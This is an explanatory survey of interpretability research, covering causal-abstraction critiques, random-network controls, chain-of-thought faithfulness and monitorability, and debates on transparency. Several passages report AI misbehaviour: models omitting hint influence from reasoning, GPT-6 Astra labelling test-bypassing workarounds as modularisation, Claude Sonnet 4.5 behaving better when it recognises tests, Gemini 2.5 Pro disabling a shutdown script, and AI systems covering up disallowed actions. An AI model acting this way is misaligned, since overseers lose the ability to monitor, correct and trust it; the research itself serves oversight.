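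This network was easy to test because its units are either on or off and their roles are known. The units of a trained network take many values, and the researcher has to choose which units to use and how to translate their values. Much of the criticism of causal abstraction concerns how much freedom these choices give the researcher.

### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the exactly-one rule. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, which are parts that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits and tried to interpret each neuron in them as a logic gate, such as "or" or "and". The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in total.

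A neuron can have several interpretations, depending on which of its values we count as "on". Suppose a neuron's value is 0.1 when two tests are both negative, 0.5 when one is positive and 0.9 when both are. It detects "at least one is positive" if the cut-off is 0.3, and "both are positive" if the cut-off is 0.7.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and using swaps to look for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with 100% accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score doesn't establish which algorithm a network runs.

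It is a serious problem that both algorithms passed the swap test. The totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the 45,543 interpretations did not have to pass that test, and most of the 159 alignments differ only in where they locate one of the same two algorithms.

Larger networks had even more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several rules at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four rules. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

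These are still toy networks, and the problem might be smaller in a language model that has to do many things at once. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should show why. They also consider whether the problem matters. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and several explanations of a network may likewise be equally acceptable if each helps people predict and control it. That standard may be enough for an engineer, but two explanations that both meet it could give a patient different reasons for the model's negative answer.

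### Matching any algorithm to any network

A concept may be spread across many neurons, so researchers often transform a layer's values before a swap and reverse the transformation afterwards. They usually allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if any reversible transformation is allowed.

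They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted off in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
- Every layer can take values that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

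The proof relies on each input producing a unique pattern of values inside the network. A complicated enough transformation can use that pattern like a lookup table, mapping it to values that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The transformation then performs the computation that is attributed to the network in the explanation.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this on the Pythia language models, using sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should predict "Juana" as the recipient. The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Of the models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. But with a non-linear transformation, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, which had random weights.

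These transformations did much worse when the test sentences contained names that were not in the data used to fit them. Testing on new names is a useful safeguard, because a real description of the network should still work for them. Linear transformations also followed the models' actual ability more closely, but Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason to prefer them. They recommend linear transformations when there is reason to think a network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade accuracy against complexity.

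This objection applies less to the addition study, because its researchers did not fit a new transformation to make each intervention succeed, and a feature they had identified from sums also changed a date in the expected way. But another replacement model might divide the same calculation into different features.

### Random networks as a control

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux and colleagues gave BERT, a language model, random weights and then ran a standard analysis on it. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Many correlations were statistically significant by the usual standard, meaning that chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the activations also told positive from negative reviews better than chance.

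The first result disappears with a standard correction for making many comparisons, which Meloux and colleagues left out on purpose. The second is harder to dismiss. One likely reason is that random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a classifier can still learn that some words are more common in positive reviews.

They therefore recommend running the same analysis on the trained network and on a randomised copy. For example, if a classifier is right 80% of the time with the trained network and 70% with the random one, training accounts for only 10 percentage points. When they applied such a test to classifiers of this kind, it removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Partly trained networks can also serve as controls and show when a feature appears during training.

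A trained network may really have several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so a random control doesn't solve the problem of multiple explanations. If a researcher switches off one mechanism, another can take over, and the first will wrongly seem to have no role. Meloux and colleagues call this overdetermination and recommend more targeted interventions.

### When two explanations are the same

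If many explanations pass the same tests, it would help to know which of them really differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can check every possible network, so they estimate this from samples. They make variants of two networks by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. Then they check whether each network's internal values are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If both networks work in the same way, it should be a toss-up. The score is

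1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s counts how often a network was closer to its own variant. Each round has two comparisons, one per network. If 10 of 20 comparisons favour the network's own variant, s/n is 1 and the score is 1. If all 20 do, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and a sorting network paired with a counting network averaged 0.01. On a version of the task with two names, models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families averaged 0.13 across families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This fits earlier findings that the two families solve the task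 differently.

The method could save a lot of work, because an explanation of a small model might also apply to a large one. But it can't identify the shared algorithm. It also relies on knowing which parts of a network don't matter, and the 85 circuits suggest that there may be no single correct set of such parts.

### Explanations built from parts

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) requires an explanation to give each part of the model a meaning, and these meanings must combine in the same way as the parts. An explanation based on the model's structure must also agree with one based on its behaviour.

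These requirements alone would allow empty explanations, such as calling every part "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that someone could rebuild each part's behaviour from its description, to within a chosen error. In the two-unit network, someone could rebuild unit 1 from "on when at least one test is positive" but not from "a step in the diagnosis". Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest.

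They would also let researchers reorganise a model into simpler parts, as long as its overall function stays the same. This could make a tangled network much easier to read. But the or-and formula, the squared formula and the lookup table all compute the same function on the four original inputs, so reorganising could replace the steps a model takes with simpler ones that it doesn't take. An explanation of the new parts would then be accurate only for the reorganised model.

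### Matching the claim to the evidence

The 2026 paper *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it distinguishes three kinds of claim. Observations can show that a feature and a behaviour occur together. Interventions can show how changing the feature affects the behaviour over a set of prompts. Counterfactual claims are about what the model would have done on the same prompt under an intervention that nobody carried out, and researchers usually can't verify them.

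The addition study contains or suggests claims of each kind:

| Claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is active when numbers ending in 6 and 9 are added | Observation | 10,000 sums |
| Replacing this feature changes the last digit of the answer | Intervention | Changes from 1995 to 1998 |
| With the feature for 1 and 2 in its place, 36 + 59 would give 93 | Counterfactual | A prediction from the two-path explanation |

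Researchers have an advantage over doctors here because they can rerun a model on exactly the same input. Anyone with access to the model could test the third claim by making the swap. Showing that the model adds all two-digit numbers this way is much harder, because that claim covers thousands of sums and many possible interventions on each.

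## Written reasoning in language models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had carried the 1 came after its answer. Many newer language models write out their reasoning before answering, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. Its steps are in ordinary language, so people can read them without first working out what a neuron or a feature means.

A language model's written reasoning can help produce its answer, because the model takes everything it has written so far as input when producing the next token. But a model could instead reach its answer internally and write steps that don't contribute to it.

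### Readable, plausible and faithful steps

In an invented example, someone asks what 12 pens cost if a pack of three costs £2. The question also includes the note "£8". The model answers £8 in all three cases.

| The step is | What the model writes | How the model got £8 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | "Shops often sell pens in packs." | It copied the note |
| Readable and plausible | "Twelve pens are four packs, and 4 × £2 = £8." | It copied the note |
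| Readable, plausible and faithful | "Twelve pens are four packs, and 4 × £2 = £8." | It multiplied the four packs by £2 |

The last two rows contain the same words, so even a careful reader can't tell them apart. To distinguish them, someone has to either remove the note, or change "four packs" to "five packs" and see whether the answer becomes £10.

A faithful step can also be wrong. If the model writes "each pen costs £2" and therefore answers £24, the mistaken step shows where the error came from.

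### Hints planted in the question

The most common test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tried this on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with 13 reasoning tasks. In one version, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always A. In another, the user suggested an answer. When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations generally left out the hint and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

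Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the suggested answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

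These percentages depend on which cases count. Suppose a hint seems to change 40 answers out of 100, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, a rate of 25%. Some of the answers might have changed without the hint, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If eight of the 30 changes where the reasoning doesn't mention the hint would have happened anyway, the hint caused only 32 changes, and the rate is about 31%.

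Whether a model acknowledges a hint depends even more on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time, possibly because a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working and so gives it something to discuss. An equal mixture of the two kinds would give an overall rate of about 48%, which is far from the rate for either kind.

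*Lie to Me* also mentions a more favourable comparison, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason. The comparison used only hints that tested whether a model would defer to the user. A faithfulness rate measured with one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence about a model's written reasoning in general.

Researchers can also look for the hint's influence inside the model. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a second language model that read the complete text, and probes applied after the reasoning did better than the second model.

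So the activations contained signs of the hint's influence before the model had written anything. This doesn't prove that the model had already chosen its answer, since a probe could instead be detecting that the model tends to follow hints on that kind of question. The probes may also have an advantage over a reader because they were trained on labelled examples. Still, the written steps seem unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a probe can predict so much without them.

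### Edits to the reasoning

Hint tests check for influences that the written reasoning leaves out. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then let the model continue from the edited version. The table shows these edits applied to the pens example.

| Edit | Text the model continues from | Answer if it uses the text | Answer if it ignores the text |
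|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Twelve pens are four packs, and 4 × £2 = £8." | £8 | £8 |
| Cut short | "Twelve pens" | Possibly wrong | £8 |
| Mistake added | "Twelve pens are five packs" | £10 | £8 |
| Paraphrase | "Three goes into 12 four times, at £2 a time." | £8 | £8 |

Unlike the other two edits, the paraphrase tests whether the original wording carried information beyond its ordinary meaning. If the answer changes when the meaning hasn't, the wording did carry such information, which is analogous to leakage in a concept bottleneck model.

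Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of the edits varied widely between tasks, and that larger models' written reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks. A larger model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning, so its answers depend less on the text.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, however. The model may have ignored "five packs", or it may have corrected the mistake. In the second case the model used the text, but the test would still count the step as unfaithful.

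A chain of thought can pass the editing test and still fail the hint test. Suppose a hint leads a model to choose a particular method, and the model then writes out that method and follows it. Editing any step would change the answer, so the answer depends on every step, but the text leaves out why the model chose the method.

### A gradient test on Qwen2.5

In June 2026, Barbiero and colleagues also ran their gradient test on the language model Qwen2.5. They had used the test on Steerling-8B's concepts, and here they used Qwen2.5's written explanation instead. A score of 0 would mean that the prediction depends entirely on the explanation.

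They repeatedly prompted Qwen2.5 for a prediction with a written explanation, and the scores were consistently above 0.8. They concluded that the information used to produce the next token is largely independent of the information in the explanation. If they used the same scale as in their plots for Steerling, a score of 0.8 would be 0.64 by their published formula, which is still a large violation.

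But gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, and text changes a whole token at a time. No word is 1% of the way from "four" to "five". The two invented models below show how much the score can differ from the effect of an edit.

| How the model works | Score | Would editing the text change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| It rounds a number t expressed by its text, then adds 0.01x, where x is an internal value between 0 and 1 | 1 | Yes |
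| It works out the answer s internally, then reports s in both the text and the answer | 0 | No |

In the first model, when t is 8.2, rounding removes any tiny change in t, so only x affects the output and the score is 1. But raising t to 10.2 raises the answer by 2, while x can change it by at most 0.01. In the second model, the text and the answer respond to the same internal value, so their gradients match perfectly, though neither produces the other.

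A score for Qwen2.5 also applies only to the prompts that Barbiero and colleagues measured. In a separate experiment, they trained a small network to satisfy the condition at a single point. It eventually did so about as well as a network built to satisfy it everywhere, but the improvement didn't extend to other inputs.

The scores are therefore good evidence that the predictions depend on things the text doesn't capture, but weak evidence that the reasoning could be rewritten without affecting the answer. Barbiero and colleagues call the explanation "external to the model computation". That description fits an explanation added after an answer better than reasoning that the model reads before it answers.

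Gradients may be more useful for finding where reasoning goes wrong. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use them to translate what happens in each layer into words, for every token of the reasoning. They track how ideas emerge, pass between layers and appear in the output, then train a classifier on these patterns to detect unfaithful reasoning. People can compare the translation with the written reasoning, though the translation must also be tested for faithfulness.

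### When the working has to pass through the text

Korbak and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful and argue that models have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough. Nearly all language models are transformers, which usually have a fixed number of layers. Each layer builds on the results of earlier ones, so a model can take only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces a token. To take more steps, it has to write something down and read it back in.

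Suppose a model can take ten steps per token, each depending on the one before. It can complete a nine-step task without writing out any intermediate work, but a 50-step task takes at least five tokens, so the model must write at least four before the answer. Those tokens must contain the results that the next steps need. The text then serves as working memory, and changing it should change the answer.

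This helps explain the low rates in the hint tests. Choosing C because a professor recommends it takes very few steps, even if the question is hard, so the model can do it without writing about it. A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have to write out a long calculation.

The argument has limits. Information has to pass through the text, but a model could write it in abbreviations that only it can follow instead of ordinary language. A model can also leave out any computation short enough to happen between two tokens, which might include its reason for choosing one method over another. And models often tend to write steps they don't need. These steps may be informative, but training could remove them without making the model less capable.

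Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the reasoning what the model did. Unfaithful reasoning can still be monitorable. If the model had written "the note says £8, but I'll show some working", the working would be unfaithful, but a reader would know that the answer came from the note.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests in which a second model, the monitor, answers questions about the first. There are three kinds:

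- **Intervention:** did a hint or other planted change influence the answer?
- **Process:** which steps did the model take on a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems?
- **Outcome:** does the output have some measurable property, such as code that cheats on its tests?

The score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of false cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of true cases and clears 90% of false ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

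Scores generally rise as the reasoning gets longer, and monitors given the reasoning do substantially better than those given only the model's actions. The necessity argument predicts this, but longer texts also give a model more chances to mention something it didn't need to write down. OpenAI has released data and code from this research so that other developers can report results for their own models.

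### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Most of the overall gap arises because Astra writes shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also writes little or no reasoning more often than Sol does. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of similar length.

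In one test, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its written reasoning looked independent of the opinion. OpenAI could detect the shift only by comparing many answers. For example, if the number of answers that agree with the patient rises from 50 in 100 to 60 when the opinion is added, the opinion probably accounts for about ten of them, but reading the reasoning doesn't show which ten.

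Astra's final answers on this test acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, even though Sol's reasoning revealed more about the opinion's influence.

Wording also mattered. On coding tasks that were impossible as stated, Astra often described its workaround as normal code modularisation, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate, and attributes most of the gap on these tasks at short lengths to the monitor's threshold. A step like Astra's describes something the model really did but gives it a misleading name, a problem that also affects named concepts and variables in code.

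OpenAI also prevented Astra from writing any reasoning. Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models under the same restriction, including some that required an immediate numerical answer, with no room to write out working elsewhere in the text. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold, measured by how long the tasks take people.

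This weakens the necessity argument for newer models but doesn't refute it. If the model that could take ten steps per token could now take 100, it would no longer need written steps for the 50-step task. It would still need them for longer tasks, and OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. But a written step that one model needs could be optional for its successor, so researchers have to repeat the tests for each new model.

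The cause of the change is less clear. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, discusses OpenAI's use of recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token. In principle, this would let the model take more steps without writing them out. The commentary also warns that some people have read too much into OpenAI's use of the technique. It quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

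OpenAI has no current plans to let users turn off Astra's reasoning completely, and is studying alternatives such as monitoring a model's activations. Finding the steps that Astra no longer writes down would require looking inside the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the sum 36 + 59.

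## Whether every step has to be understandable

Nobody has found every step that a large language model takes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying diagrams of these steps for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those had gaps. How much this matters depends on what people need the understanding for. Some writers want every step of an important decision to be open to inspection. Others would accept an understanding at one level of description, or good test results with no understanding at all. Others think it is unfair to demand that models show their steps, because people can't show their own either.

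### Errors that an unreadable step can hide

The best reason to make every step readable is that nobody knows in advance which step will contain a mistake. Rudin (2018) gives a medical example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Zech and colleagues noticed that their neural network for X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the images. The word refers to the type of X-ray machine and contains no information about the patient's lungs or bones. A model like this can become much less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment.

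Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether an unreadable step uses a forbidden input. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the program of racial bias. Rudin argues that this inference was unsound because race is correlated with age and criminal history. A model that imitates COMPAS could therefore use race to predict its scores even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history.

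COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, which a judge who sees only the final score cannot detect.

Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that the CORELS program learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. According to its documentation, COMPAS is also simple enough to interpret, but its owner keeps it secret.

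Rudin does not require every step to be understandable. In Rudin's account, an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form", either to make it useful to someone or to make it respect what people know about the subject. For example, the number of rules may be limited, or predicted risk may never fall as the number of prior arrests rises. A large neural network could obey the second constraint and still contain thousands of steps that nobody can read, so Rudin places models on a spectrum from lightly constrained to fully transparent. Unlike the digit researchers' 2021 definition, Rudin's does not require models to copy human thought.

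Rudin's proposed policy is also conditional, banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Rudin believes that interpretable models often lose a negligible amount of accuracy when the inputs are already meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than any choice of algorithm did.

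Extending this argument to every step has two problems. First, readable steps don't ensure that anyone will find an error. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the formula were worse at correcting its mistakes. Second, people sometimes find errors in models they can't fully read. Zech and colleagues were studying an opaque network, and Rudin accepts that an explanation method would also have exposed the word "portable". Rudin's case for readable models is strongest where a readable model can be just as accurate, which is much easier to achieve with arrest records than with photographs or general text.

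### Understandable at which level

"Every step" is also ambiguous, because a computer's steps can be rules, lines of code or the switching of transistors. Few people would want to check a diagnosis at the level of transistors. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and different people may need different ones. The table shows what each kind means for the two-test model, treating the squared formula as its code.

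| Transparency | What a person knows | In the two-test model | A mistake this could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The algorithm as a whole | It outputs yes when exactly one test is positive | The rule is medically wrong |
| Structural | How the code carries out the algorithm | It subtracts B from A and squares the result | The programmer forgot the squaring, so some patients get −1 |
| Run | What happened on one occasion, with a particular machine and particular data | It received 0 for this patient's test A | The laboratory had sent a 1 |

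A health regulator might need only functional transparency, while a patient who suspects a mix-up needs to know what happened in one run of the program. Someone with all three kinds of transparency would still not understand the transistors, but would not need to for these purposes.

 

But people who choose a level to suit their purpose have to do so before they know where the problem is. The description "yes when exactly one test is positive" is correct for all three versions of the model on the original data. Only someone who knew the code could have warned the clinic that the squared formula gives 0 when both tests come back as probabilities of 0.5. Users can do without the lower levels most of the time, but somebody needs to be able to examine them when conditions change.

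### Good test results in place of readable steps

The ethicist Alex John London (2019) argues that medicine has long managed without understanding every step. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. Theories about why treatments work have often been wrong, so London trusts careful trials more than plausible explanations. By the same standard, a hospital should judge a diagnostic model on its demonstrated accuracy.

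In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) treats interpretability as a means to other ends, which people can sometimes reach more directly. Someone worried about discrimination, for example, could compare a model's error rates for different groups without reading any of its steps. According to Erasmus and colleagues, Krishnan argues that a preoccupation with defining interpretability makes transparency look like the only remedy for problems caused by opacity. They are persuaded that other remedies exist, but don't think this is a reason to give up on defining interpretability. They also find it odd to conclude that people can't assess whether a highly accurate system is trustworthy, since accuracy should itself count towards trust.

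Testing works only if the tests resemble the situations that matter. A trial in which the pneumonia model decided whom to admit might have exposed its error about asthma, but it would have endangered patients with asthma.

Unlike a drug, a language model can behave differently when it detects a test. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being evaluated, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

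This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on test results alone. But it doesn't support demanding that every step be understood, since the researchers needed to identify only one direction and left most of the model's steps unexplained.

### One standard for machines and another for people

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) object that people who demand full transparency from machines apply a double standard. A judge or a doctor gives reasons for a decision, and nobody asks what their neurons were doing. The reasons may not even be accurate, as the shoppers who chose between identical stockings showed. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if ordinary reasons are good enough from people, similar explanations should be good enough from machines.

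The argument works well against anyone who would reject a model for having a single unreadable step, since that rule would also disqualify every human expert. It is a weaker defence of opaque models in general. A hospital can ask a doctor how a different symptom would have changed the diagnosis, and colleagues with the same training can judge the answer. A doctor's bad habit also affects mostly that doctor's own patients, whereas one model may repeat the same error in hundreds of hospitals.

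Machines are also easier to inspect than people, because engineers can change a step and rerun the same case. It may be reasonable to expect more of machines for that reason alone. Rudin's proposed rule avoids the comparison with people, because it depends on whether a readable model would do the job as well as an opaque one.

### Chess concepts that had no name

Even if some steps must be understandable, people don't necessarily need to have the concepts involved already. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

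AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues started with positions where two versions of the program chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, a large difference at that level of play, so these positions probably involved something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones from its search. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred continuation scored at least as high as the others at every move. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison. Among directions that met these conditions, they favoured those with few non-zero numbers. They treated each resulting direction as a candidate concept.

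Most candidates failed one of two checks:

- **Could another network learn it?** Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new ones. This check removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Was it new to people?** They tested whether patterns of activation from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the direction better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

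Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first check and 17 or 18 would pass both.

Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and attempted further puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing the examples. In one position, most players would capture on the h5 square with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans. Schut and colleagues had not put the concepts into words, and relied on the players to generalise from examples.

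Four players are too few to show much more than that people may be able to learn such concepts. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. Comparing scores before and after also can't separate the effect of learning the concepts from the effect of practice or of studying any strong moves. Schut and colleagues did separate these effects for the student networks, which learned more from positions chosen to illustrate a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

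The results don't show whether ordinary players could learn the concepts, and a grandmaster who chose the same move as AlphaZero may have had a different reason for it. Still, the study suggests that a step can be understandable even if it uses a concept people don't already have. Requiring that the concept be teachable seems better, though it's unclear how many of AlphaZero's steps would meet that requirement. The discarded 97.6% may include concepts that apply to only one position as well as concepts that are too difficult to teach.

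### A refused phone contract

European courts have had to decide what counts as an intelligible explanation for someone with no technical training. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. A court in Vienna held that the customer was entitled to, among other things, the data behind the score and the mathematical formula.

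The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

The Court held that a company can't meet this requirement merely by supplying a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of all the steps, because neither is a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that this goes further than earlier guidelines, which said only that companies did not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data,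 as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

The explanation should also let people understand which of their data the system used and how much different data would have changed the result. Suppose a credit score starts at 500, adds 10 points for each year at the same address and subtracts 60 for each unpaid bill, and the operator requires at least 480 for a contract. A customer with four years at the same address and two unpaid bills scores 420. A useful explanation would be that the unpaid bills caused the refusal, and that with one fewer the customer would have scored 480 and got the contract.

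In 2018 Rudin complained that the GDPR left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The ruling's words "actually applied" suggest that an explanation must be faithful, but the ruling doesn't require a complete list of steps. Rudin also doubts that it is enough to tell people what change would have reversed a decision, partly because a model may leave out circumstances that a human decision-maker should consider.

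The ruling concerns what a company owes the person affected, so it doesn't settle how much the company's engineers or a regulator should understand. CDBF reports that a company can't cite trade secrets to withhold the information from the authority or court, which must then weigh the competing interests. An expert may therefore need to examine details that would be useless to the customer.

### Two research groups change course

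Researchers who once hoped to explain whole networks have also become more selective. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of future AI, and measure its progress on tasks with clear results. They argued that nearly complete understanding still seemed far off, but that partial understanding had already proved useful.

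Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team had spent much of 2024 on the method, often trying to reproduce activations more accurately without knowing how much accuracy would be enough. They learned more from practical tests. For example, classifiers built from a few readable features mostly did not cope better with unfamiliar data, contrary to the team's expectations. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

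Researchers could sometimes explain a model's behaviour well enough with simpler methods than examining its neurons. In one experiment, while solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that this happened because it was unclear which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

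Critics worry about what this approach will miss. One commenter on the announcement argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Nanda and colleagues agreed that some researchers should continue with basic science, but thought too many already preferred it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later forum post, objects that methods for looking inside a model are judged by the same measures as methods that don't look inside and need fewer resources. On this view, the research that continues will be whatever scores well, even if it produces little understanding.

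Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and work that describes what models do at several levels of abstraction.

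Lindsey gives more urgent reasons than a lack of progress. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic with Claude Mythos 5.2, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. To find out why, investigators may need to examine the model's activations.

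Both changes are decisions about how to use limited time, and neither group claims that the unexplained steps are harmless. Other researchers are more optimistic about understanding the components themselves. Cammarata argues that networks are built from parts that people can understand, and Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's own fellowship programme, reported encouraging results for individual neurons ten days before Lindsey's announcement. If they are right, understanding most of a network's steps could take much less work than either group has assumed.
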